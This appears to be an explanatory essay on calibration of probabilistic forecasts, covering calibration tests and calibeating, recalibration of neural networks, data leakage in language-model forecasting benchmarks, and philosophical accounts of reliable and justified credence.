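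Here, a set of sequences is small, or of first category, if a list of nowhere dense sets, possibly an infinite one, covers it. A set is nowhere dense if every history can continue in some way that rules the set out for good. For example, the set "the frequency stays between 0.29 and 0.31 from day 1,000 on" is nowhere dense because a long enough run of rain would push the frequency above 0.31. Dekel and Feinberg prove that for every process there is a small set that contains the actual sequence with probability 1, so an expert can always pass. They also prove that any particular small set has probability zero under most processes, meaning all except a set of processes that is itself of first category, so if Bob guesses a small set, he fails with probability 1 under most processes.

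Their theorem requires that Alice has no idea which processes are possible. The set of all sequences in which the frequency of rain settles on a value is also of first category. Bob could name that set without knowing anything about the weather, and he would pass whenever each day has the same independent chance of rain, whatever that chance is. Processes whose frequencies settle are rare in the technical sense, but they might be most of the processes a forecaster meets in practice. If Alice believes that rain has a stable long-run frequency, she shouldn't be impressed when Bob names this set.

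Another limitation is time, because no finite record can prove Bob wrong if he names the sequences that are dry from some day onward. Dekel and Feinberg give a version where Bob names a closed, nowhere dense set that he thinks has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Under most processes, a wrong guess then fails within some finite number of days with probability at least 1 − ε, but that number depends on the true process, which Alice doesn't know.

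Comparing two forecasters is more practical. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and separately Feinberg and Stewart, published tests that do this in 2008. The basic idea is to see which forecaster gave the observed weather a higher probability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8 every day, the expert says 0.8 and the other forecaster says 0.5. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in the expert's favour by 1.6, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.4. After 30 days, 24 of them rainy, the odds are about 320 to 1. If one forecaster knows the true process, the chance that the other ever gets ahead by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, whatever that process is.

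Comparing two forecasters to find the expert works only if one of them really is an expert. If both are ignorant, one may still win. The comparison also fails to separate an expert from someone who makes nearly the same forecasts, including someone who copies the expert's.

Sandroni's theorem also assumes that the ignorant forecaster can carry out any strategy, however much calculation it takes. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test for which this assumption matters. To pass it under every process, an ignorant forecaster would have to solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. If they are, a forecaster with realistic computing power will fail under some processes. But an ignorant forecaster can still pass the ordinary calibration test with little computation. The two-forecast procedure needs only two running totals and a random number, and the finer procedure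 needs only a few more totals.

### Calibration without losing expertise

Calibration is useful even though ignorant forecasters can achieve it. A traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70% can follow the same rule in every city with calibrated forecasts, without studying each local forecaster's habits. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to order more than its badly calibrated sales forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and well-calibrated neural network replaced the old model, the retailer lost money until the team stopped making the adjustment.

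In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Expertise shows in the score's refinement component, which relabelling the forecasts cannot improve. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so that after one rainy day following a dry one there is a 90% chance of more rain. A forecaster who has noticed this can group all such days together, with a refinement error of only 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, within the group. The two-forecast procedure would not find the pattern, so an expert who switched to it would be sure of calibration but would no longer be using that knowledge.

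An expert can avoid this choice. Correcting the expert's forecasts at the end would remove their calibration error and leave refinement unchanged, but nobody knows the frequencies until then. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do almost as well from day to day by replacing each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the previous days when the expert gave that forecast. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the expert's Brier score by the expert's calibration error, apart from an amount that shrinks over time.

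Suppose the expert says 0.7 on five days, and the weather on those days is rain, dry, dry, rain, dry. On the first day there is no record, so the new forecaster repeats 0.7. Its next four forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Its squared errors over the five days add up to 2.03, compared with 1.65 for the expert. With hindsight, the best constant forecast would have been 0.4, which gives a total of 1.2.

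The running average has done worst so far, but its disadvantage compared with hindsight grows very slowly. On the i-th day, the extra cost is 1/i times that day's squared error, so after n days the total is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≤ ln n + 1

If the expert says 0.7 on 100 days and it rains on 40 of them, the best single forecast has a total squared error of 24, the running average has at most 29.6, and the expert has 33. The expert's total error exceeds that of the best single forecast by another 0.09 each day, while the running average's extra error from lacking hindsight grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. For an expert who uses eleven different forecasts, this extra error averages at most 0.087 per day after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000.

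This is close to what histogram binning does for a network, except that the frequencies come from the stream of cases instead of a separate calibration set. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it only compares the running average with the best single number for the whole period. Suppose a network is right on 88% of its first 1,000 answers at a certain confidence and, after the questions get harder, on 70% of the next 1,000. The running average ends at 0.79, which is also the best single number for the whole period but is nine points too high for the current questions.

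The new forecasts need not be calibrated, because the running average keeps changing and may take a different value each day. Foster and Hart therefore add a randomised version that balances its errors separately within each of the expert's groups. In the long run, this version is calibrated to within the spacing of its forecasts, and its refinement error is essentially no higher than the expert's, but it needs much more data. With eleven possible forecasts for each of the two forecasters, the bound on the excess error is 0.12 after 10,000 days and 0.015 after 100,000, apart from a small rounding error.

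The calibeating forecaster needs to know only the expert's forecasts, nothing about the weather itself. Low refinement error in a set of forecasts is therefore evidence that either the forecaster or someone they relied on could tell days with different weather apart, but it doesn't show which.

### Expertise depends on the scoring rule

The calibeating results described so far all concern the Brier score. In the 2026 version of *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask whether the guarantees hold for other proper scoring rules. They consider only bounded rules, which excludes log loss because its penalties can be infinite.

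For calibration the answer is yes. If M limits how much a rule's penalties can vary, they prove that

calibration error under the rule ≤ M × √(calibration error under the Brier score)

A Brier calibration error of 0.0001 therefore means an error of at most 0.01M under any such rule. This matters to users because each decision problem has its own proper scoring rule, with the user's losses as the penalties. Under that rule, the calibration error is exactly the extra loss a user incurred by trusting the forecasts instead of replacing each forecast value with whichever number would have worked best. If the forecasts are calibrated, no user could have gained in the long run by consistently reading 0.7 as 0.6, even if the forecaster is ignorant.

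Calibeating doesn't carry over in the same way. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them rainy, and two forecasters, here called E and F:

- E says 0.2 on five days, one of which is rainy, and 0.8 on the other five, four of which are rainy.
- F says 0 on two dry days, 1 on two rainy days and 0.5 on the other six, three of which are rainy.

Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores consist entirely of refinement error:

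| Scoring rule | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Spherical score | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |
| Share of wrong yes-or-no answers | 0.2 | 0.3 |

F calibeats E under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule. The difference in spherical score is tiny, but the difference is large for someone who only needs to decide whether rain is more likely than not, since E's forecasts lead to two mistakes in ten days and F's lead to three. But F is more useful to someone who acts only when the chance of rain is at least 0.9, because it identifies two days on which to act and E identifies none.

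The running-average rule can also fail when the scoring rule has a sharp threshold. Suppose the weather alternates between dry and rainy, starting with a dry day, and the expert gives the same forecast every day. The running average starts at 0.5, then is exactly 0.5 before each dry day and below 0.5 before each rainy one. A user who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy day, while someone who always carried an umbrella would be wrong only half the time. Foster and Hart prove that the running average works for every scoring rule whose penalties change with the forecast at a bounded rate.

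For sharp thresholds, the new forecaster has to be calibrated for each pair of forecasts, the expert's and their own. If the expert says 0.2 and the new forecaster says 0.5, it must rain on about half of the days with that pair. The randomised version of calibeating meets this condition, and Foster and Hart prove that it therefore works for all bounded proper scoring rules at once. In their example, F is calibrated and beats E's Brier score but doesn't meet this stricter condition.

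A tester who wants to use refinement to identify the better expert therefore has to choose a scoring rule first. E and F have each noticed something about the weather that the other has missed, so which of them is the better expert depends on the decisions people will base on their forecasts. If one forecaster's groups subdivided the other's, no choice of rule could reverse the ranking.

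## Does cheap repair make calibration weak evidence about how credences were formed?

The separability argument starts from the success of recalibration and ends with a claim about evidence:

1. An engineer can usually make a badly calibrated model pass a calibration test by fitting a small correction to its outputs.
2. The correction doesn't change the process that formed the credences.
3. Therefore, a model can pass the test even if a poor process formed its credences.
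4. If a model can pass a test despite a poor process, a pass is at most weak evidence of a good one.
5. Therefore, passing a calibration test is at most weak evidence that a good process formed the credences.

For now, a good process is one that responds to the evidence in each case roughly as it should.

Premise 1 is true of most models that researchers have tried to correct, provided the test cases resemble the calibration set. Premise 2 depends on what counts as part of the process that forms the credence. Suppose a network gives a credence of 0.9, and a temperature fitted to the calibration labels changes it to 0.7. A hospital that buys the network and the correction together may count both as part of the process, in which case the correction has improved the process. The separability argument is only about the network, which the correction leaves unchanged.

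Step 3 follows from the two premises, and Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster supports it independently. Foster and Hart come close to making the whole argument when they reject calibration as a test of expertise.

The mistake is in step 4. A healthy person can test positive for a disease, but a positive result is still strong evidence of illness if nearly everyone who is ill tests positive and only one healthy person in a thousand does. Likewise, we can't infer how often poor processes pass a calibration test compared with good ones just from knowing that a poor process can pass.

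### How much a pass is worth

Bayes's theorem turns that comparison into a measure of evidence:

odds of a good process after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good process) / P(pass | poor process)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises the odds that the process was good.

Suppose an auditor thinks at first that a good process and a poor one are equally likely. The pass rates in this table are invented:

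| What the auditor knows | Good process passes | Poor process passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a good process after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the outputs | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |
| Someone corrected the outputs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A correction is as likely as not | 0.775 | 0.525 | 1.5 | 60% | 32% |

The last row averages the two above it. A good process passes with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, and a poor one with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

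With these numbers, a pass is fairly strong evidence if the auditor knows that the outputs are raw, and no evidence if the auditor knows that they are corrected. The fourth step of the separability argument should therefore be that a pass is weak evidence if a poor process would pass almost as often as a good one. Easy repair makes this true when repair is likely, not merely possible. But even a fairly small chance of repair matters. If the auditor puts it at 10%, the ratio falls from 6 to 3.4, and the chance of a good process after a pass falls from 86% to 77%.

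A failed calibration test is still informative to an auditor who doesn't know whether anyone corrected the model's outputs. The auditor should lower the probability of a good process to 32%, almost as far as if they knew the outputs were raw. Corrected models rarely fail, so a failure makes it 93% likely that nobody corrected this one. However, a corrected model can also fail because the questions have become harder since the engineer fitted the correction, and such a failure is weak evidence about the network.

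The last row also assumes that repair is independent of the quality of the process. If careful teams both build good processes and recalibrate them, repair might be 80% likely for good processes and 20% likely for poor ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3. If engineers mostly correct models they know to be poor, swapping those two figures gives a ratio of 0.86, so a pass would be slight evidence against a good process.

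Even without repair, good processes don't always pass calibration tests more often than worse ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, but is less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.01. In a single conclave, at most one of the five front-runners can win, so the frequency among them is either 0% or 20%, and a 10% forecast can't match it. Over many conclaves the disadvantage could disappear.

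The ratio of 6 therefore does not apply to calibration tests in general. Błasiok and colleagues point out that whether a network is calibrated after training depends on its architecture, data and training method, so an auditor would have to estimate the pass rates for the kind of model being tested.

### What an auditor has to ask

An auditor can't tell from the forecasts and outcomes whether training or an engineer produced the calibration, and has to learn about repair from the developer. If the developer discloses a temperature, the auditor can multiply the corrected logits by it to recover the network's original outputs, and test those instead. The first row of the table then applies rather than the second. Isotonic regression merges some scores, so the auditor can't reverse it and needs the original outputs.

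Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question about theories. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus describe three scientists. The first predicts a new result and then confirms it by experiment. The second collects evidence and changes her theory to fit it. The third secretly does the same, then announces the known result as a prediction. Predictivists hold that successful prediction generally supports a theory more than fitting does, so the third scientist claims more support than she has. Accommodationists think that all three theories have equal support and that her lie is irrelevant to the evidence.

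Even if a developer conceals a recalibration map, the corrected system may have predicted new outcomes. If the developer fitted the map on one set of labels and the auditor tests the system on another, the system's predictions are real, although the developer has hidden how much of their success is due to the network. But if the developer fitted the map on the answers to the test questions, the corrected system hasn't predicted anything, so the auditor also has to ask which labels the developer used.

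Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data may be a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. By this standard, there is little wrong with fitting one temperature on thousands of labels, even if the developer reports calibration on the same labels. Fitting isotonic regression on a few hundred labels is much riskier. A developer can help readers judge the risk by also reporting the score with a correction fixed in advance, as Alur and colleagues did for the AIA Forecaster.

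*Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl 2013) argues that no general rule forbids using the same data to tune a model and to support it. Suppose a scientist thinks a quantity rises in a straight line and uses measurements to find the slope. Those measurements favour some slopes over others, and they can also favour a straight line over a rival theory, by an amount given by the likelihood ratio. Steele and Werndl contrast this with the philosopher John Worrall's suggestion that data used to build a specific theory within a general one support the specific theory but not the general one. Many climate scientists refuse to count tuning data as evidence for their own models, which they "calibrate" in a different sense from recalibrating a network, by adjusting uncertain quantities until a model matches past observations. An auditor might likewise refuse to count the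 calibration labels as evidence about the network at all.

If Steele and Werndl are right, the labels used to fit a temperature can still be evidence about the network. Two networks may have very different log losses on the same 5,000 images even when each uses its best-fitting temperature. Fitting the temperature removes differences in the networks' overall confidence, but not in how well they sort the images.

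Selecting among models can weaken calibration as evidence, as repair does, without changing any model's outputs. A developer might train several candidate models, run the auditor's test on each and submit one that passes. With the raw pass rates from the table and five independent candidates, a developer with a good process finds a passing model 99% of the time, and a developer with a poor process does so 41% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2.4, and with twenty candidates it falls to 1.1. The effect would be smaller if the candidates were checkpoints from one training run, because those resemble each other.

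Some of the selected models will have passed by luck, and the auditor can catch them with new questions. But one lucky guess can affect many questions at once, as Paleka and colleagues describe. If several forecasting models each treat a different result of the 2024 US presidential election as certain, those that guess right will do well on every question that depends on the election, and one of them will probably top the ranking. New questions about 2025 wouldn't expose the winner if they depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

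Other selected models will be truly calibrated and will pass again. Their calibration may still be weak evidence about training, because the developer could have picked the one checkpoint in twenty whose confidence happened to match its accuracy. The auditor therefore needs to know how many candidates there were and whether the developer chose the model partly for its calibration.

### Four claims about origin

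A "good process" could mean several things, and cheap repair doesn't weaken the evidence for all of them equally.

Forming credences well could mean being sensitive to evidence, so that a credence rises when the facts of a case make the answer more likely. Even without repair, calibration alone is not good evidence of this, because a forecaster can be calibrated by always giving the overall frequency. With repair, a network may also respond much too strongly to the right facts, and temperature scaling can hide the error.

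It could also mean coherent updating, in which new evidence changes a credence by the amount that Bayes's theorem requires. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to 100 statements on Monday, of which 70 are true, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 30 are true. On Tuesday the forecaster has forgotten everything and gives 0.5 to all 200. The forecasts are calibrated on both days, but no new evidence justified the change. A calibration test on each day's forecasts would not detect this, even if nobody had recalibrated the forecasts.

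Repair makes updating harder to judge. In log odds, Bayes's theorem is a sum:

new log odds = old log odds + log(likelihood ratio of the evidence)

If a blood result is nine times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, it should raise a credence of 0.5 that a patient is ill to 0.9. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.9 to 0.75, which would be the right credence if the result were only three times as likely in ill patients. If the network had raised its credence to 0.9 on that weaker result, the same temperature would correct the update. The corrected credences therefore don't show how strongly the network itself responds to evidence.

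Sincerity is separate from calibration, because a sincere report must match an internal credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have such credences but find the current evidence inconclusive. They also distinguish measuring a model's credences from getting it to produce calibrated numbers; the calibrated numbers are enough for many practical purposes. Stephanie Lin and her co-authors, whom they quote, noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, whatever its own credences were.

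The separability argument is strongest here. Keeling and Street argue that any credences a model has are presumably encoded in its weights, while the user chooses the temperature. They therefore treat unusual temperatures as distorting and suggest that 1, the value normally used in training, is the least arbitrary choice. If a model has an internal credence of 0.9 and reports 0.9, correcting the report to 0.7 may make it more accurate but no longer sincere. Passing a calibration test after such a correction is not evidence that the model reports its credences.

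Finally, someone might want credences that don't depend on an arbitrary starting point. Suppose a diagnostic network weighs symptoms correctly but starts from a 50% chance of disease in a population where only 10% of patients are ill. Every logit is then 2.2 too high. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.2 removes this error, so passing a calibration test after Platt scaling is no evidence about the starting point. Temperature scaling can't remove the error, so passing after temperature scaling is still evidence that the starting point suited these patients, though possibly by coincidence.

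An auditor therefore needs to know the form of the correction as well as whether there was one.

### Information that a correction cannot supply

A defender of calibration can reply that a useful correction requires informative scores. An engineer can calibrate a network whose scores are pure noise, but only by giving nearly every case the same probability. For a calibrated forecaster, the Brier refinement error is

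r(1 − r) − variance of the forecasts

where r is the overall frequency. In the earlier example, forecaster C's forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.04, which is exactly how much lower C's refinement error is than that of B, who always said 0.5. Forecasts that are both calibrated and spread out must therefore contain information about individual cases. If the engineer's map used only the network's scores, the information came from the network.

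A calibrated record can still be evidence about the network. In the table, good and poor processes pass equally often after repair, but the table doesn't show how much their forecasts vary. An auditor who also checks this variation can often rule out a network with uninformative scores.

Finer tests also help. Rescaling with a single temperature leaves many errors within groups of cases and many contradictions between related forecasts, so a poor process is less likely to pass tests for these problems after repair. If a repaired good process passes with probability 0.6 and a repaired poor one with probability 0.2 (these numbers are also invented), the likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 1. Engineers can also repair subgroup calibration and coherence, but only for groups and related questions they have thought of. The auditor should therefore wait until the developer has finalized the correction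 before choosing which groups and questions to test.

### Copied prices and leaked answers

Even low refinement error doesn't show whose expertise produced it, because a system can get its information from someone else's forecast.

The language-model forecasters tested on ForecastBench show how easily this could happen. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a contract gives a probability for the event, and developers have often included that price in the prompt. Alur and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the price on these questions, of which there were 76:

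| Forecast | Price in the prompt? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | no | 0.116 |
| Language model without search | yes | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |
| Language model with search | no | 0.085 |
| Language model with search | yes | 0.075 |

The best earlier language-model forecaster on the full benchmark scored 0.109 on these questions with the market price in its prompt. A one-line program that copies the price would have beaten both that forecaster and the model without search, even though the program contains no information about politics or economics. The program's low refinement error would come from the traders who set the price.

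Removing the price from the prompt may not prevent copying, because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, human forecasts may be in a model's training data or search results. For example, traders on the site Manifold had been forecasting since May 2023 whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many had published their reasons.

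Leaked answers are a bigger problem, because they can make a system look better than any honest forecaster. Researchers often test models by asking them to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. Alur and colleagues describe a search for "Google stock price analysis" that could return an article stating whether Alphabet's share price had reached the level in question. The way researchers choose questions can also give away answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Paleka and colleagues note that if this question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

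A partial leak is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a forecast that moves part of the way from an honest forecast to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a leak moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes 75% of it. Suppose the model would forecast 0.4 for every event without the leak. Moving halfway changes this to 0.7 for events that happened and 0.2 for those that didn't. These forecasts aren't calibrated, but they sort the events perfectly. A recalibration map fitted on similarly leaked questions could change 0.7 to 1 and 0.2 to 0, making the forecasts perfect even though the leak moved them only halfway to the outcomes.

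To measure the effect of leaks, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on nearly identical text. One copy's text included news-style documents stating the outcomes of past forecasting questions, and the other's included the same documents with the outcomes removed. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no such documents. With 64 documents per question, the leak lowered the Brier score by 0.063, and a single document lowered it by about 0.01. The benefit at 64 documents was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth, because a model gains more from an answer it couldn't have predicted. A good score on hard past questions is therefore especially suspect.

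### Evidence about the route

Zhang and Stadie prove that, when a model is tested on past events, we can't determine how much of its score comes from leaked answers from the forecasts and outcomes alone. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions settled before its training data ended, its score without the leak could be anything from 0.10 to 1. Collecting more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow the range.

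The usual check for memorization compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. But a model can legitimately know more about periods close to its cutoff, which produces a similar gap. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, whose answers they couldn't have memorized. Four models still did significantly better on the older of these questions.

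An auditor needs other evidence, and the most direct way to get it is to change the model's inputs. If a forecast follows a false market price in the prompt while the news stays the same, the price is affecting the forecast. If a diagnosis changes when someone alters a mark left by the scanner but not when they alter the signs of disease, the network is relying on the wrong feature. These tests can distinguish ways of forming credences that produce identical scores on ordinary cases, because each would lead the model to respond differently to the change.

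Removing evidence can be just as informative. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines language models that read central-bank statements to help forecast the economy. A model trained on later news may remember that inflation rose after a 2021 statement instead of inferring it from the text. The study therefore also has models predict later outcomes from a date alone. If they do as well as they did with the statement, they probably didn't need to read it. The study also compares versions of one model trained up to different dates, to check whether they do better on outcomes their training data could have included. Economic data limits both tests, since a single year contains too few differing outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters.

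Comparing a model with a suitable control can reveal leakage without changing the model's inputs. Real forecasting skill should change gradually around a training cutoff, while memorized outcomes stop there, so a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five other models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious.

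Novel cases are useful because nobody can have stored their answers. For forecasts, the safest cases are events that haven't happened yet. Events after a developer's stated training cutoff are less safe, because the stated date may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was a month later, it gave the correct date of a November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The model might have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting, but Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the only firm limit on what it could have learned in training.

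A model can copy even its forecasts of future events, since many of them have current market prices. One way to test for copying is to check whether combining the model's forecasts with the price is more accurate than using the price alone. Alur and colleagues did this with the AIA Forecaster on 1,610 forecasts from 322 markets. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster. Adding a mere copy of the price couldn't have improved the score, so the AIA Forecaster had some information that the price lacked, even though it was less accurate on its own.

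Alur and colleagues also ran the AIA Forecaster on markets that were still open, withheld the prices and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with news search and 0.361 without it. Since the events hadn't happened, leaked answers can't explain the result, and the difference is large enough that the forecasts very likely depended on the news the system found. That news may have included other people's forecasts, which an auditor could check by removing those articles and running the system again.

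## Does origin matter once the numbers are right?

If an auditor discovers that a diagnostic network is calibrated only because of a fitted temperature, the hospital can go on using the corrected probabilities, because they still match the frequencies. Whether anything is wrong with them depends on what makes a credence good, which statisticians and philosophers disagree about.

Of the three forecasters in the earlier example, A assigns 0.9 to statements of which 70% are true and 0.1 to statements of which 30% are true. B assigns 0.5 to every statement. C assigns 0.7 and 0.3 where A assigns 0.9 and 0.1, so temperature scaling can turn A's forecasts into C's.

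### Judging forecasts by outcomes alone

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging forecasters only by the forecasts they issue and the outcomes that follow. How they reached the forecasts does not matter, nor does what they would have forecast if earlier outcomes had been different. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, call this the weak prequential principle ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential").

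A statistician can check a method for finding patterns in data by having it forecast each case before using that case's outcome. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial on the approach, explains that no case can then help to forecast itself, so the method gets no credit for fitting outcomes it has already used. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, has the same advantage, but it allows two cases to help forecast each other.

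The statistician doesn't need to know how the forecaster works. For forecasts p and outcomes y (1 for true, 0 for false), one suitable measure is

Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p)

If every forecast is the true probability given what has happened so far, this number is usually between −2 and 2 after many cases, whatever process generates the outcomes. For A's 100 forecasts of 0.9, it is (70 − 90)/3, or about −6.7, far below that range. For C's forecasts of the same statements, it is 0.

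After the repair, A's forecasts are the same as C's, so the principle requires the same verdict on both. The temperature is part of how the forecaster works, as long as the engineer fitted it to earlier cases. B's forecasts are calibrated too, but the principle allows the statistician to use other measures as well. The Brier score, like calibration, depends only on forecasts and outcomes, and C scores better on it than B.

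The principle is about forecasts already on record. A hospital also wants to know how well the network will perform on next year's patients, and two systems with the same record may perform differently on unfamiliar cases. Someone can therefore accept the principle and still care about origin as a guide to future performance.

### Seidenfeld's objections to calibration

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration is a poor standard even for judging a record. In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2018) gives two supporting examples. Suppose that whenever a person has a credence in a proposition, they also have one in its negation. Exactly half of these propositions are true, so the person can guarantee perfect calibration by assigning 0.5 to everything. Someone who assigns 0.99 to a single true proposition and 0.01 to its negation isn't perfectly calibrated, although their credences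 are much closer to the truth.

Seidenfeld also objected that a calibration score encourages hedging in the short run. Suppose a forecaster has said 0.7 on nine days, six of them rainy, and thinks there is a 90% chance of rain on the tenth. If she says 0.9, her expected calibration error over the ten days (the mean squared gap between forecast and observed frequency) is 0.010. If she says 0.7, it is 0.001, because rain would bring the frequency for her 0.7 forecasts to exactly 70%. She does better by ignoring her evidence about the tenth day. The Brier score doesn't reward this, since saying 0.7 instead of 0.9 raises her expected penalty for that day from 0.09 to 0.13.

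By Dawid's calibration theorem, every coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, so this certainty can't help anyone choose between two coherent opinions.

These are objections to using calibration alone, which would rank B and C equally. They are not reasons to prefer C to the repaired A, because A's forecasts were informative before the repair and still are.

### Calibrated processes

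Many philosophers think a good record isn't enough to justify a credence. Pettigrew describes two people, Aafira and Halim, who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that a sunny day follows about nine out of ten days like today, while Halim is confident just because he likes the sun. Their credences will be equally accurate whatever the weather tomorrow, but only Aafira's seems justified.

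Reliabilists explain the difference by how the two people formed their credences. In the usual version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, such as looking at something in good light. But a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so reliabilists need another way to measure how reliable a process is when it produces credences.

Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, rejects the average Brier score as a measure of reliability. Suppose one process detects red patches in trees and gives a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there. A cardinal is there 70% of the time, since berries are red too. Another process detects blue patches and gives a credence of 0.6 that a blue jay is there, although one is there 95% of the time. The second process has the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, even though it uses good evidence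 poorly and the first makes the best possible use of weaker evidence.

Dunn therefore measures reliability by the calibration term of the Brier score and leaves out the refinement term. On this measure, the cardinal process has an error of 0 and the blue jay process has an error of 0.35², or about 0.12. A process that gives middling credences can be as reliable as one that gives extreme ones.

Unlike Dawid, Dunn also counts credences that the process would have produced in similar circumstances. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks him a question. Jane always happens to be one of the students he tells the truth, so everything she has learned from him is true. Her method still isn't reliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier in the queue.

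For the same reason, C and the repaired A can differ in reliability even if their records are identical. Suppose harder statements could easily have come up, and only 60% of those that A rates at 0.9 would have been true. C would have adjusted for the difficulty and output 0.6. A would still have output 0.9, which the temperature would have lowered to 0.7. C is therefore more reliable on Dunn's account, but the two are equal under the prequential principle because their actual forecasts are the same.

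B is perfectly reliable if half the statements would also be true in similar circumstances. Dunn accepts this kind of result and compares it to the case of a person who sees a tiger running towards them and believes only that either there is a tiger or there isn't. That person has a serious problem, but they are not unreliable.

B lacks refinement, which Dunn illustrates with two ways of diagnosing broken fingers. The first gives a credence of 0.7 that any swollen finger is broken. The second also considers pain, and gives 0.9 if the pain is severe and 0.5 if it is slight. Among 100 patients with swollen fingers, 45 of the 50 in severe pain have a fracture, as do 25 of the 50 in slight pain. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor would choose the second because its refinement error is lower, at 0.17 compared with 0.21.

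Dunn suggests that refinement may measure something close to what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called power, the ability to give true answers to many of the questions a person wants answered. On this view, C and B are equally reliable, but C has more power. Recalibration makes A more reliable without changing its power.

### Which process should count?

Every credence comes from several processes at once, depending on how we describe them. If someone sees a piece of red cloth and becomes confident that it is there, the process could be forming that credence whenever things look this way, or doing so only in good light. The second is more reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and for a repaired network it affects the verdict directly:

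| Process | Forecast for A's first 100 statements | Reliable on Dunn's account? |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 0.9 | No |
| The network with its temperature | 0.7 | Yes, if similar cases have the same frequencies |
| Training any network and then recalibrating it | Depends on the network | Usually, even if the network is poor |

The separability argument concerns only the first process. The third is an engineer's working method. All three descriptions are accurate, so we can't choose among them using Dunn's definition alone.

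Pettigrew adopts a solution from Juan Comesaña, who describes processes by the ground of a belief, meaning the part of the input that the person takes into account. The relevant process is then "giving this credence to this proposition on this ground". The repaired credence of 0.7 is based on the network's score of 0.9, and 70% of statements with that score are true, so the credence is right for its ground.

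This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because we still have to choose the ground for the credence. If the ground is the network's score, a recalibrated credence of 0.7 passes because it matches the frequency of correct predictions at that score. If the ground is the combination of features that produced the score, the frequency may be 90% for some combinations and 50% for others, so 0.7 is wrong for both.

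### Credences and their grounds

In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang thinks calibration leaves out evidence. He imagines a forecaster in a city where it rains on 20% of days. The forecaster says 20% every day without looking at the weather data, and is calibrated. But if strong evidence arrives that it will rain on Wednesday, a credence of 0.2 for Wednesday is no longer justified.

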